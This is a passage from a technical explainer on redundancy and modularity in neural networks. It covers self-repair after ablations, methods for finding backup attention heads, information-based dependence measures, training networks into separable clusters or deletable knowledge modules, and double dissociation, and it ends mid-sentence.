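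Part of this compensation occurs because later components stop counteracting the removed one, not because the model has redundant information. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to a logit and a later MLP block always subtracts 60% of what that layer added. The net contribution is 5 − 3 = 2. Removing the attention layer also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2, although the layer's direct effect was 5. By the formula, later components compensated for 60% of the loss, but the model has no second source for the missing information.

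McGrath and colleagues found that the share of the response due to MLP blocks grew with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of its variation. Almost all of the response there was reduced suppression by MLP blocks, and backup by other attention layers contributed almost nothing.

When a later layer restores a logit, it may or may not also restore the information that the removed layer sent to other components. The difference matters for bridge dependence, but McGrath and colleagues note that their results fit both possibilities and that telling them apart would require removing several layers together.

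The researchers who first described backup heads in GPT-2 small suggested that dropout caused them, since it encourages duplicated work. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break components, which would reward robustness in a similar way, but they didn't test this.

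### Self-repair of single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed individual attention heads on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. For Pythia-1B and several other models they used a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

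$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair, on average, for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested. The repair was incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on many tokens, but these showed no clear relation to the total effect of removing it. No fixed correction factor could turn such total effects back into direct ones.

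The formula also measures the net effect of repair and damage. If later components needed the head's output, removing it makes them perform worse, which counts as negative self-repair. A head with 0.4 of repair and 0.4 of later damage would score zero. A self-repair value can therefore be low even when later components depend strongly on the head and compensate strongly for its loss.

Self-repair even appeared in the last layer, where it might seem impossible. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP blocks in the same layer run side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. If *σ* and *σ′* are the divisors before and after the removal, then

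$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that *σ*/*σ′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where the head mattered most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they used resampled values, 99% when they used means and 100% when they used zeros. Across their experiments, they estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of MLP neurons that stop erasing the head's contribution, with different neurons involved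 on different prompts.

How much normalisation hides depends on the metric. Rescaling multiplies the logits of wrong tokens too. If the right token's logit is 3 higher than a wrong token's, the 2% increase adds 0.3 to the right token's logit but only 0.06 to the difference. Scores based on logit differences are therefore less affected by this kind of repair.

### Searching for backups after a removal

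An experimenter who suspects a backup still has to find it among hundreds of components. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can be insufficient. In their toy case, a main path supplies a signal *q*, a backup has the activation *b* = 1, and the output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

When the main path works, *q* is 1 and the output is 1 whatever *b* is, so removing the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give the same two results. Once the main path is gone, *q* is 0 and the output equals *b*, so the whole output comes from the backup.

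Their method, conditional co-ablation, avoids this by comparing each component's effect with and without a known set *R* of main components, as outlined earlier. In full, it has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate component by itself and measure the size of the change in the logits.
3. Remove *R* and record the new logits as a second reference.
4. With *R* still missing, remove each candidate as well and measure the change from the second reference.
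5. Subtract the size found in step 2 from the size found in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

Gong and colleagues measure size as the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model and averaging over prompts.

The sign of the result distinguishes the two receivers at the start of this section. Let *R* be input *A* and the candidate be *B*. Removing *A* increases the effect of removing *B* from 0 to 4 for max(*A*, *B*) and decreases it from 4 to 0 for min(*A*, *B*).

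### What conditional co-ablation recovered

The main test used the IOI circuit's three primary name-mover heads and their eight known backups. With no heads removed, the right name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three primary heads lowered this lead by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30.

Gong and colleagues also measured what each group of heads added directly to that lead.

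| Heads | Direct contribution in the intact model | After removing the main name-movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so about half of the heads' compensation came from outside the known backups. Some of the other heads' increase was probably reduced suppression, since their combined contribution had counted against the right name.

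To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. This control is useful for measuring any total effect, because it shows how much of the effect a particular group of components had offset.

The method's score of 0.941 means that it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best gradient estimate in the intact model did so 67% of the time. Measuring effects only after removing the main heads gave only 76%, because heads that were important all along also rank highly on that measure. The method's ranking was less accurate at the top, with only four of the eight known backups in the top eight and about six in the top 20.

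Two controls support the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for ones whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. When they used the 16 closest matches as *R*, the ranking of the backups was worse than chance. In the second control, they froze the normalisation divisors, and the 94% figure rose to 98%, so rescaling didn't create the signal.

The labels could have favoured the method, because earlier researchers had identified the backups by removing the main name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore identified a second set of five likely backups from attention patterns and weights, without removing anything, and the method ranked these equally well.

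Their proof covers only perfectly dormant backups. Real backups are partly active from the start, so they can be detected in an intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the main name-movers reached 93%. But components that are active together may not replace each other, so a correlation can suggest candidates for a removal test, but the test is still needed.

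Evidence for the selected heads as a group is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed their top eight heads together with the main name-movers and compared the result on each prompt with the result of removing the known backups. The lead differed by 0.99 on average, which is not much better than the 1.24 for random sets of eight.

The advantage is also less clear in other models, where no one has labelled the backups. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing random ones, but it did more damage than removing those chosen by ordinary single ablation in only five of the eight models. Averaged over families, a gradient method applied to the intact model scored slightly higher than conditional co-ablation, at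 6.86 against 6.70. Greater damage doesn't prove that the removed heads are backups, so this test doesn't show which method identifies backups best.

### Cost and use for dependence

With 141 candidates, the method takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the normal run, about twice as many as single ablation. Scoring with 48 prompts on one graphics card took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. The method requires no gradients. Testing each candidate separately with each of the three main heads would take 567 runs and would still not detect interactions among more than two heads.

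This takes little compute only if *R* is known in advance. Otherwise, just testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint removals, and it might still miss a backup that responds only when three heads are missing.

To compute a dependence score, an experimenter could apply the same procedure to bridges by cutting one bridge that leads into a sub-network, then testing which other bridges have become more important to the sub-network's output. A bridge that becomes more important probably carries information that overlaps with the cut bridge's, though an MLP block could also cause this increase by responding nonlinearly to two different signals.

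In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used conditional co-ablation to check whether redundancy had distorted a comparison of circuits. The check covered only 10 to 14 components, which were far from reproducing the full model's behaviour, so it couldn't rule out redundancy in the much larger circuits that the comparison relied on.

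### Can one head substitute for another?

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them can respond to another's removal. They could still do overlapping work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, tested this by removing one head, *i*, and rescaling the output of another head in its layer, *j*, to bring the model's output as close as possible to normal. Their score for a given input is

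$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining change after rescaling } j}{\text{change from removing } i}$$

If removing *i* changes the output by 10 and the best rescaling of *j* reduces the change to 4, the score is 0.6. The score for replacing *j* with *i* can be different.

Chen and colleagues found that the best substitutes for an attention head in an image model were hard to predict. A candidate's importance, estimated from gradients, had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with its substitutability. Similarity between the two heads' weights, outputs or attention patterns had almost no correlation with substitutability. Low importance or a similar output is therefore poor evidence that another head does the same job.

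The best substitute also changed with the input. Across 32 unrelated images, the most common winner among five candidates was best for only 31%. If the winner were random for each image, the most common one would still be best for about 29%, so the results were close to random. The best substitute was much more stable when the researchers changed only an image's colours slightly, with 83% agreement.

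Substitutability rose with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. The best substitute's average score was 0.27 in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.44 in the one with 14 billion. Larger layers have more heads to choose from, which by itself raises the best score. But when each head had only two candidates, the average still rose from 0.16 to 0.27. In small models that Chen and colleagues trained under matched conditions, widening the layers raised the score, while adding layers to the standard 12-layer model hardly changed it.

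These scores describe what an experimenter can achieve by choosing a new scale for each input to match the normal output. The model doesn't do this rescaling itself, whereas self-repair is a response that occurs within the model. A high score can also arise because *j* happens to push the output in the right direction on one input, without carrying the same information as *i*. Substitutability is therefore evidence only of potential redundancy.

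### Supervision at every layer

If redundancy comes partly from training, a different training method might reduce it. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two small transformers with six layers and six heads per layer on school-level instructional text. Both had an unusual design that keeps the original token embeddings in a separate stream and adds a learned gate to each head. The control learned only from the errors of its final prediction. The other model also made a prediction after each earlier layer, and its training loss was

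$$L = L_6 + 0.1 \sum_{l=1}^{5} \frac{l}{6}\, L_l$$

where *L_l* is the error of the prediction after layer *l*. The idea is that a layer with its own target has less reason to leave work to later layers or to duplicate it.

Kerce then set pairs of heads to zero and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The third task, Winograd schemas, requires using knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to.

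| Task | Test cases | With supervision at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender of pronouns | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that supervision at every layer exposes modularity that redundancy normally hides, but the evidence for this is limited. The ratio of 23 compares two averages whose 95% confidence intervals both include zero. The capitalisation result rests on eight cases, and a heatmap in the same paper gives −2.7% and −0.7% for what appears to be the same comparison. The spread of the Winograd effects is more informative. Its standard deviation is 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control, so removing these heads changed individual predictions much more in the supervised model.

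But the heads were all in the last layer, so no later attention layer could compensate for their removal. The Hydra effect between attention layers therefore can't explain the control's small response. Only the last layer's MLP block and the final normalisation could have masked an effect of removing the heads.

Kerce also removed heads at the same positions in both models, although two separately trained models may use different heads for the same task. The heatmap suggests that they did. In the control, removing the pair of heads associated with capitalisation changed the gender results by −3.3%, a larger change than either gender effect in the supervised model, so the control was sensitive to at least some removals.

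Removing one group of heads can have a larger effect than removing another because other components duplicate less of the first group's work, or just because the first group contributes more to the output. Three invented models, each with two heads, *A* and *B*, show why removing one head at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

| Invented model | Effect of removing *A* | Effect of removing *B* | Effect of removing both | Joint effect divided by the sum |
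|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent heads, large contributions | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Independent heads, small contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

Kerce's control could resemble either the second or the third model, so the experiment shows greater sensitivity to the removal of particular heads but does not establish whether redundancy fell. Redundancy may even have risen on some tokens. In the supervised model, 26% of predictions had settled by the second layer, compared with 5% in the control. If early layers already hold the final answer for those tokens, later layers that produce it again may be more redundant.

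A test for redundancy would first locate the relevant heads in each model independently, then remove them separately and in combination. With less redundancy, the effect of removing heads together would be closer to the sum of the effects of removing them separately, whatever the size of those effects. Comparing direct and total effects for heads in earlier layers would then show whether supervision had also reduced self-repair.

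## Whether low dependence shows modularity

A low dependence score means that one part of a model uses little information from the others. It doesn't mean that the parts do different jobs, and a high score doesn't mean that the division between them is unclear.

Suppose a system with two parts reads a shopping list and writes the total price in words. An adder sums the prices and passes on a whole number from 1 to 100, and a speller turns that number into words. If an experimenter replaces the number with its average, the speller writes the same words for every list, so it depends entirely on the adder. But the division of labour is still clean, because someone could replace the adder with a pocket calculator and the speller would work exactly as before.

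Suppose two complete copies of this system read the same list, and the final output averages their predictions. Neither copy receives anything from the other, so the dependence between them is zero. But they do the same job, and removing one does not change the output.

| Invented system | Dependence between the parts | Do the parts have different functions? | Effect of removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|
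| Adder and speller | Total for the speller, zero for the adder | Yes | The answer is lost |
| Two copies of the whole system | Zero | No | None |
| One part adds prices, the other translates the list | Zero | Yes | One task fails, the other is unharmed |

A dependence score singles out the adder and speller but can't distinguish the two copies from the two separate tasks. The late layers of large language models could resemble either case, since they seem to refine predictions mostly independently of each other.

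Béna and Goodman list four properties that a functional module should have, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's definition:

- It carries out only part of a larger function.
- It responds only to certain kinds of input.
- Damage to it doesn't affect how other modules work.
- It has restricted access to information outside itself.

A low dependence score is mainly evidence of restricted access. It is imperfect evidence even of that, because it measures how much outside information a part needs, which can differ from how much it receives. For example, the speller can't do anything useful without the adder, but it only ever receives one number.

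### Measuring how much information crosses

A system can also count as modular if its parts exchange little information compared with what flows inside them. By this standard, the adder and speller are modular, because a number from 1 to 100 carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

The amount can be much smaller. In the earlier verb example, the external input to the sub-network is 4 for nine texts in ten and 6 for the rest, so it carries

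$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

Replacing that input with the best constant raised the loss by about 0.32. The input carried 0.47 bits, which is 0.33 in the natural-logarithm units of the loss. The two figures agree because the model used all the information in the input and had no other source for it. If later components ignored the sub-network, the input would still carry 0.47 bits, but replacing it with a constant wouldn't affect the loss.

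The standard measure of how much information two activations *B* and *C* share is their mutual information:

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} p(b,c)\, \log_2 \frac{p(b,c)}{p(b)\,p(c)}$$

The mutual information between two parts is zero if they are statistically independent. But parts can share information without exchanging any. The two copies compute the same total from the same list, so their mutual information is as high as that between the adder and the speller.

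The input text determines everything a transformer computes in a normal run, so it doesn't help to count only the information two parts share beyond what the text determines. That count would be zero even when one part uses information from another.

An intervention solves both problems. The experimenter sets *B* to a value drawn at random from those it normally takes, regardless of the text, and measures how much information *C* then contains about that value:

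$$I_{\text{do}}(B \to C) = \sum_b p(b) \sum_c p(c \mid \text{do}(b))\, \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid \text{do}(b))}{\sum_{b'} p(b')\, p(c \mid \text{do}(b'))}$$

The term do(*b*) means that the experimenter has set *B* to *b* rather than only observing it. If all totals are equally common, the measure gives 6.6 bits for the adder and speller and zero for the two copies. The intervention is the same as resampling, described earlier, but the experimenter counts the bits that get through instead of measuring the size of the change.

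To extend the measurement from one connection to the modularity of a whole network, an experimenter could divide the network into two groups in many different ways, measure how much information the groups exchange in each division, and compare the average with the lowest value. If the average is 20 bits and the lowest is 2, the ratio is 10.

One problem with this proposal is that GPT-2 small's 144 heads can be split into two groups in about 10⁴³ ways, so an experimenter can't test them all and may miss the best division. Another is that very small groups tend to receive little information just because they are small. The measure therefore needs a correction for size, and the choice of correction could determine which division scores best.

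Counting bits is difficult because activations are continuous. Experimenters usually sort them into bins, but ten bins can register at most 3.3 bits and a hundred bins at most 6.6, so the result depends partly on the number of bins. The formula also covers only one sender and one receiver, while groups that span several layers can send information in both directions.

A more basic problem is that the measure gives its best possible score to the two copies, which have no specialisation. They exchange nothing, so the lowest exchange is zero and the ratio is infinite. The measure describes only how the parts communicate, so a test of modularity also has to examine what they do.

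### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman designed small networks in which they could control the connections between two modules and test what each module does. Both modules are recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other over several time steps. Each receives an image of one handwritten digit. The whole network must return one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise.

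Each module has to recognise its own digit, but it needs only one bit from the other module, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. Identifying that digit would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The task therefore gives the modules a natural way to specialise.

The neurons within each module are densely connected. Between modules, Béna and Goodman allowed only a fraction *p* of the possible connections, from a single connection in each direction up to all of them. They measured structural modularity with *Q*, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance. With *n* neurons per module, there are 2*n*² connections inside the modules and 2*pn*² between them, so a share of 1/(1 + *p*) is inside. By chance it would be half, which gives

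$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

*Q* is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the modules are completely separate. Like the isolation ratio described earlier, it is based on counts of connections and doesn't measure what they transmit.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** They froze the trained network and trained a separate network to identify each digit from one module's activity.
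- **Ablation:** They trained a network to identify the digits from both modules together, then removed one module and measured how much performance fell.
- **Correlation:** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used correlation alongside two other measures. One retrained only the final readout of a module, after a bottleneck of five neurons. The other searched for the 5% of the network's weights that could best recognise a digit, and counted how many of them were in each module. The results were then converted into a specialisation score:

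$$\frac{M(\text{own digit}) - M(\text{other digit})}{M(\text{own digit}) + M(\text{other digit})}$$

For example, a module that allows 90% accuracy on its own digit and 30% on the other scores (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The score is 0 for a module that allows 90% accuracy on both digits, but also for one that allows only 10% on both, so the raw accuracies matter too.

By each measure, specialisation increased as connections became sparser, but it stayed low until very few were left. The earlier version used 100 neurons per module, which makes 10,000 possible connections in each direction.

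| *Q* | Connections in each direction | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | About 1,800 | Little or none |
| 0.40 | About 1,100 | The weight-based measure begins to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | About 100 | The retraining and correlation measures begin to rise |
| 0.50 (rounded) | 1 | Highest on all three measures |

The later version, with 25 neurons per module, also found only weak specialisation at *Q* values above 0.4. A network can therefore be close to maximum structural modularity while each module still holds information about both digits.

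The threshold may be so extreme partly because the task requires so little communication. Even 100 connections can carry far more than the single bit it needs, which leaves room for other information. Béna and Goodman raise this possibility and suggest testing tasks that require more communication. The threshold could shift in such tasks, so 0.49 shouldn't be applied to other networks.

A dependence score would probably have shown a different pattern. Without information about the other digit, a module can't determine whether its own digit is the right answer, so cutting all the connections should harm performance even in the most specialised networks. These networks would resemble the adder and speller, which have different functions but share a narrow, essential connection. The three measures of specialisation don't test this, because none of them leaves a module in place and removes only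 its input from the other module.

### When specialisation appears

Béna and Goodman also varied the task and the architecture. Modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since each digit then gave information about the other. Modules specialised more when the two inputs came from different sets of letters, and when neurons or connections were scarce.

When both modules received both digits, specialisation depended most on the number of neurons. It appeared when a module became too small to recognise both digits by itself. This is relevant to transformers because every component can read from a shared residual stream. Restricting the connections between two groups would do little to separate their functions if both could get the same information from the token embeddings.

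When the modules competed to give the final answer, one often came to play the main role in choosing it, while the other supplied context. The first module could identify both digits, so the measures showed low specialisation, even though choosing the answer and supplying context are arguably different functions. A low score can therefore mean that the experimenter tested for the wrong functions.

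Specialisation also changed over time within a single run. With many connections, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images were noisy, it continued to fall, because each time step gave the modules more useful information to share. If one digit appeared before the other, the later digit's module temporarily specialised in the earlier digit.

A single score averaged over a run would hide these changes, just as an average over texts can hide rare dependence.

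### Training a network to form separate clusters

Restricting connections in advance is only one way to produce structural modularity. Golechha and colleagues instead rewarded networks for separating during training. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and measured clusterability, the share of the squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

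Squaring the weights gives large ones more influence. If a matrix has one weight of 3 inside a cluster and one of 1 between clusters, *C* is 9/10, whereas without squaring it would be 3/4. The training loss was the usual prediction error minus *λC*, where *λ* sets how strongly training favors separation.

They first tried to find clusters in ordinary networks, grouping neurons by the weights between them or by how similarly those weights changed during training. This gave a clusterability of about 0.6 for two clusters in an image classifier, where chance is 0.5. Grouping by weight changes helped only slightly. As with the pruned classifiers described earlier, the clusters were more separated than chance but not well separated, so the result is compatible with *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which reports that trained networks are often more clusterable than randomly initialised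 ones.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, clusters were in most cases no better than chance before the model was trained to separate them, and almost completely separate afterwards.

| Number of clusters | Chance | Before | After two rounds of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
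| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

The values below chance suggest that the search may have missed better divisions. The printed algorithm groups the neurons on each side of the matrix separately and has no step for pairing the groups. An arbitrary pairing could give even a well-separated matrix a bad score. The table is therefore stronger evidence that training can produce separate clusters than that ordinary networks lack them.

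For the trained separation, Golechha and colleagues divided each matrix into four equal blocks and let training adapt the network to them, rather than searching for natural groups. A small transformer for modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock) solved its task completely with every component fully clustered. In the language models, they separated only the MLP blocks' weight matrices, so the clusters could still communicate through attention and the rest of the residual stream.

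The paper reports that overall performance didn't fall for the models and tasks studied, but in its own results, a version of Google's Gemma trained for separation did worse on chemistry questions than an ordinary version.

### Separate clusters without separate functions

Golechha and colleagues used two interventions to test what the clusters do. The OFF intervention sets one cluster's activations to zero to test whether that cluster is necessary. The ON intervention sets the activations of all the other clusters to zero to test whether one cluster is enough on its own.

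In the image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But clusters in the ordinary classifier also specialised in particular classes, so the special training hadn't created this specialisation. In Gemma, there was hardly any specialisation by chemistry topic, with or without the special training.

The results for GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. With only one cluster active in a layer, the model trained for separation failed on 80% of examples, a much higher rate than the ordinary model's. The main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same results on how many clusters could solve an example alone. According to the main text, most examples in the separated model have only one or two such clusters, but according to the appendix, many have three. These results therefore don't show whether separation made the clusters more self-sufficient.

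The ON intervention comes closer than most experiments to testing a module alone, but it removes only the other clusters in the chosen component. Earlier layers still supply their normal outputs. A cluster that passes the test can work without the other clusters in its component, but it may still depend on all the earlier layers.

Training a classifier for separation made its circuits smaller. For each image class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it. The resulting circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average in the ordinary classifier than in the separated one.

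They argue that deleting connections between clusters can't explain the difference in circuit size, because the penalised connections make up only 0.37% of the model (1,024 of 271,424 parameters). That figure appears to count the weights inside the clusters instead of those between them. A 64 × 64 matrix with four equal clusters has 1,024 weights inside the clusters and 3,072 between them, and those 3,072 are about 1.1% of the model. This share is still far too small to explain the difference, so their argument holds.

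Smaller circuits make a computation easier to understand because there are fewer connections to examine. But a smaller circuit can still span several clusters or share a cluster with other functions, so its size isn't evidence of specialisation.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Another approach is to assign each module a function in advance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method developed at the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM is meant to confine potentially dangerous knowledge, such as virology, to a part of a language model that a developer can remove for most users.

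GRAM adds a few extra neurons to every MLP block for each sensitive subject, and these neurons form that subject's module. Training depends on the type of text:

1. On virology text, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely.
2. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works well on such text whether or not the module is present.
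3. After training, the developer deletes the modules for subjects that a user shouldn't have access to.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. They compared deleting a module with filtering, which means training a separate model without the sensitive text. Deletion removed knowledge nearly as effectively as filtering, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything.

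They then fine-tuned the reduced models on the removed subjects, as an attacker might. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. After MaxEnt, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, the model recovered nearly to the level of the one trained on everything. This suggests that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A low score right after an intervention can therefore be misleading if the remaining components still contain most of what the model needs to recover.

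GRAM also did well when half of the training data had no subject labels. Roland and colleagues kept all the modules active for unlabelled text so that the relevant one could learn from it. Deleting a module then removed more knowledge than filtering did, because filtering treated unlabelled sensitive text as general text.

### What the modules do without the model

These deletion tests show what the model does without a module. The general weights depend on the module very little for general text but a great deal for virology text, as they should if the method works.

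None of the reported tests shows what a module does without the rest of the model, because they all keep the general weights active. A virology module probably couldn't do much alone. It consists only of MLP neurons, so it has no embeddings and no attention heads to move information between positions. It reads only its own outputs and those of the general weights, unless other modules are active.

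The loss score could measure this dependence. A score of 1 would mean that giving the module only average inputs does as much harm on virology text as deleting the module, so the module contributes nothing without the general weights' information about the text.

GRAM could still succeed with such a score, since restricting access to virology requires only that the general model work without the module. But a developer who wanted to study the module separately, or move it to another model, would need to know how much the module depends on the general model. Dependence can be low in one direction and high in the other, so a report should specify which direction was measured.

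One experiment does provide evidence about how the modules affect each other. Virology performance was just as good with all four modules active as with the virology module alone. But when Roland and colleagues combined several LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to an existing model, performance fell in every category.

GRAM trained at most one of its modules at a time, so the virology module had little chance to learn to rely on the other three. The result mainly shows that the others don't interfere with it. A developer can therefore create 16 configurations from one training run by switching each of the four modules on or off.

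Roland and colleagues tested GRAM in models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal worked better in larger models. They describe the research as preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to production models.

### Double dissociation

GRAM's modules are groups of neurons because they were trained to be. In a network without that training, functions may be separate without occupying separate neurons. Suppose two neurons carry two quantities, *a* and *b*, with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2, and later components can recover *a* as half the sum and *b* as half the difference.

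Setting the first neuron to zero gives (0, 2), so the recovered values are 1 and −1, which are both wrong. But removing the direction in which both neurons increase together gives (1, −1), so the recovered value of *a* is 0 while *b* is still 1. So the same network looks entangled when an experimenter removes neurons and perfectly modular when they remove directions.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied whether this happens in trained networks. They used double dissociation, which neuroscientists treat as the gold standard for modularity. It requires that damage to one part harm one function and spare another, and that damage to a different part do the reverse. They measured it with an index:

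$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\; 0\big)$$

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the drops in accuracy on the task that each removal targets, and *c₁* and *c₂* are the drops on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger unintended one.

In one experiment, recurrent networks received noisy information about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. For each task, Saha and colleagues looked for a subspace (a set of directions in the network's activity) and removed it at every time step. The table gives average accuracy over ten networks.

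| What Saha and colleagues removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended effects are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended effects are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Perfect dissociation would usually give about 0.37 here rather than 1, because guessing between two answers is right half the time.

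The small unintended effects show that each task depends little on the other task's subspace. But removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so both also rely on the rest of the network. Double dissociation therefore doesn't show that a part can work alone.

### Neurons or subspaces

Saha and colleagues looked for separate functions at three levels. They assigned whole neurons to each task (unit-level modularity), then allowed any rotation of the network's activity (orthogonal modularity), and finally allowed directions that aren't at right angles to each other (linear modularity). Each level includes all the divisions available at the previous one.

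They applied this to recurrent networks with 256 neurons, trained on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. These two tasks share no computation. Some networks used the activation function softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at both high and low inputs.

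| How Saha and colleagues divided the network | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces with directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure, because most of the neurons respond to both tasks. Removing neurons supports that conclusion, but removing subspaces contradicts it. A search for a better assignment of whole neurons raised the tanh index only to 0.08.

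If an experimenter chooses a set of neurons as the sub-network, a high dependence score may mean only that some functions are split between those neurons and the rest of the network. Heads and MLP blocks have natural boundaries in a transformer, but the directions they read from and write to may divide the computation differently.

A flexible enough search might find apparent modules in any network, but two tests by Saha and colleagues showed that flexibility alone didn't produce their result. When they applied random divisions with the same amount of stretching as the learned ones to the motion and colour networks, the index averaged 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned divisions. When they shuffled the correct answers before searching for subspaces, it averaged 0.010.

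The method also found almost no dissociation between tasks that share a computation. The best index was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh when one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to compare them after a delay. Saha and colleagues describe such pairs as non-modular, but a low index doesn't show that the whole network is non-modular. Suppose the network had one module for comparing and one for remembering. Damage to the comparing module would harm both tasks, so the index would be low even though the modules had different functions.

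The adder and speller would also fail the test, because removing either one destroys the answer. A high index is therefore good evidence that two functions are separate, but a low index can mean either that one function uses the other's output or that both use the same module.

### The evidence from language models

Saha and colleagues looked for separate subspaces for syntax (a sentence's grammatical structure) and semantics (its meaning) in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. For each sentence, they generated paraphrases, as well as sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They then trained one subspace to place paraphrases close together and another to do the same for sentences with matching structure.

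They tested the subspaces by retrieval, which means checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in a subspace are of the right kind. The score for syntax was

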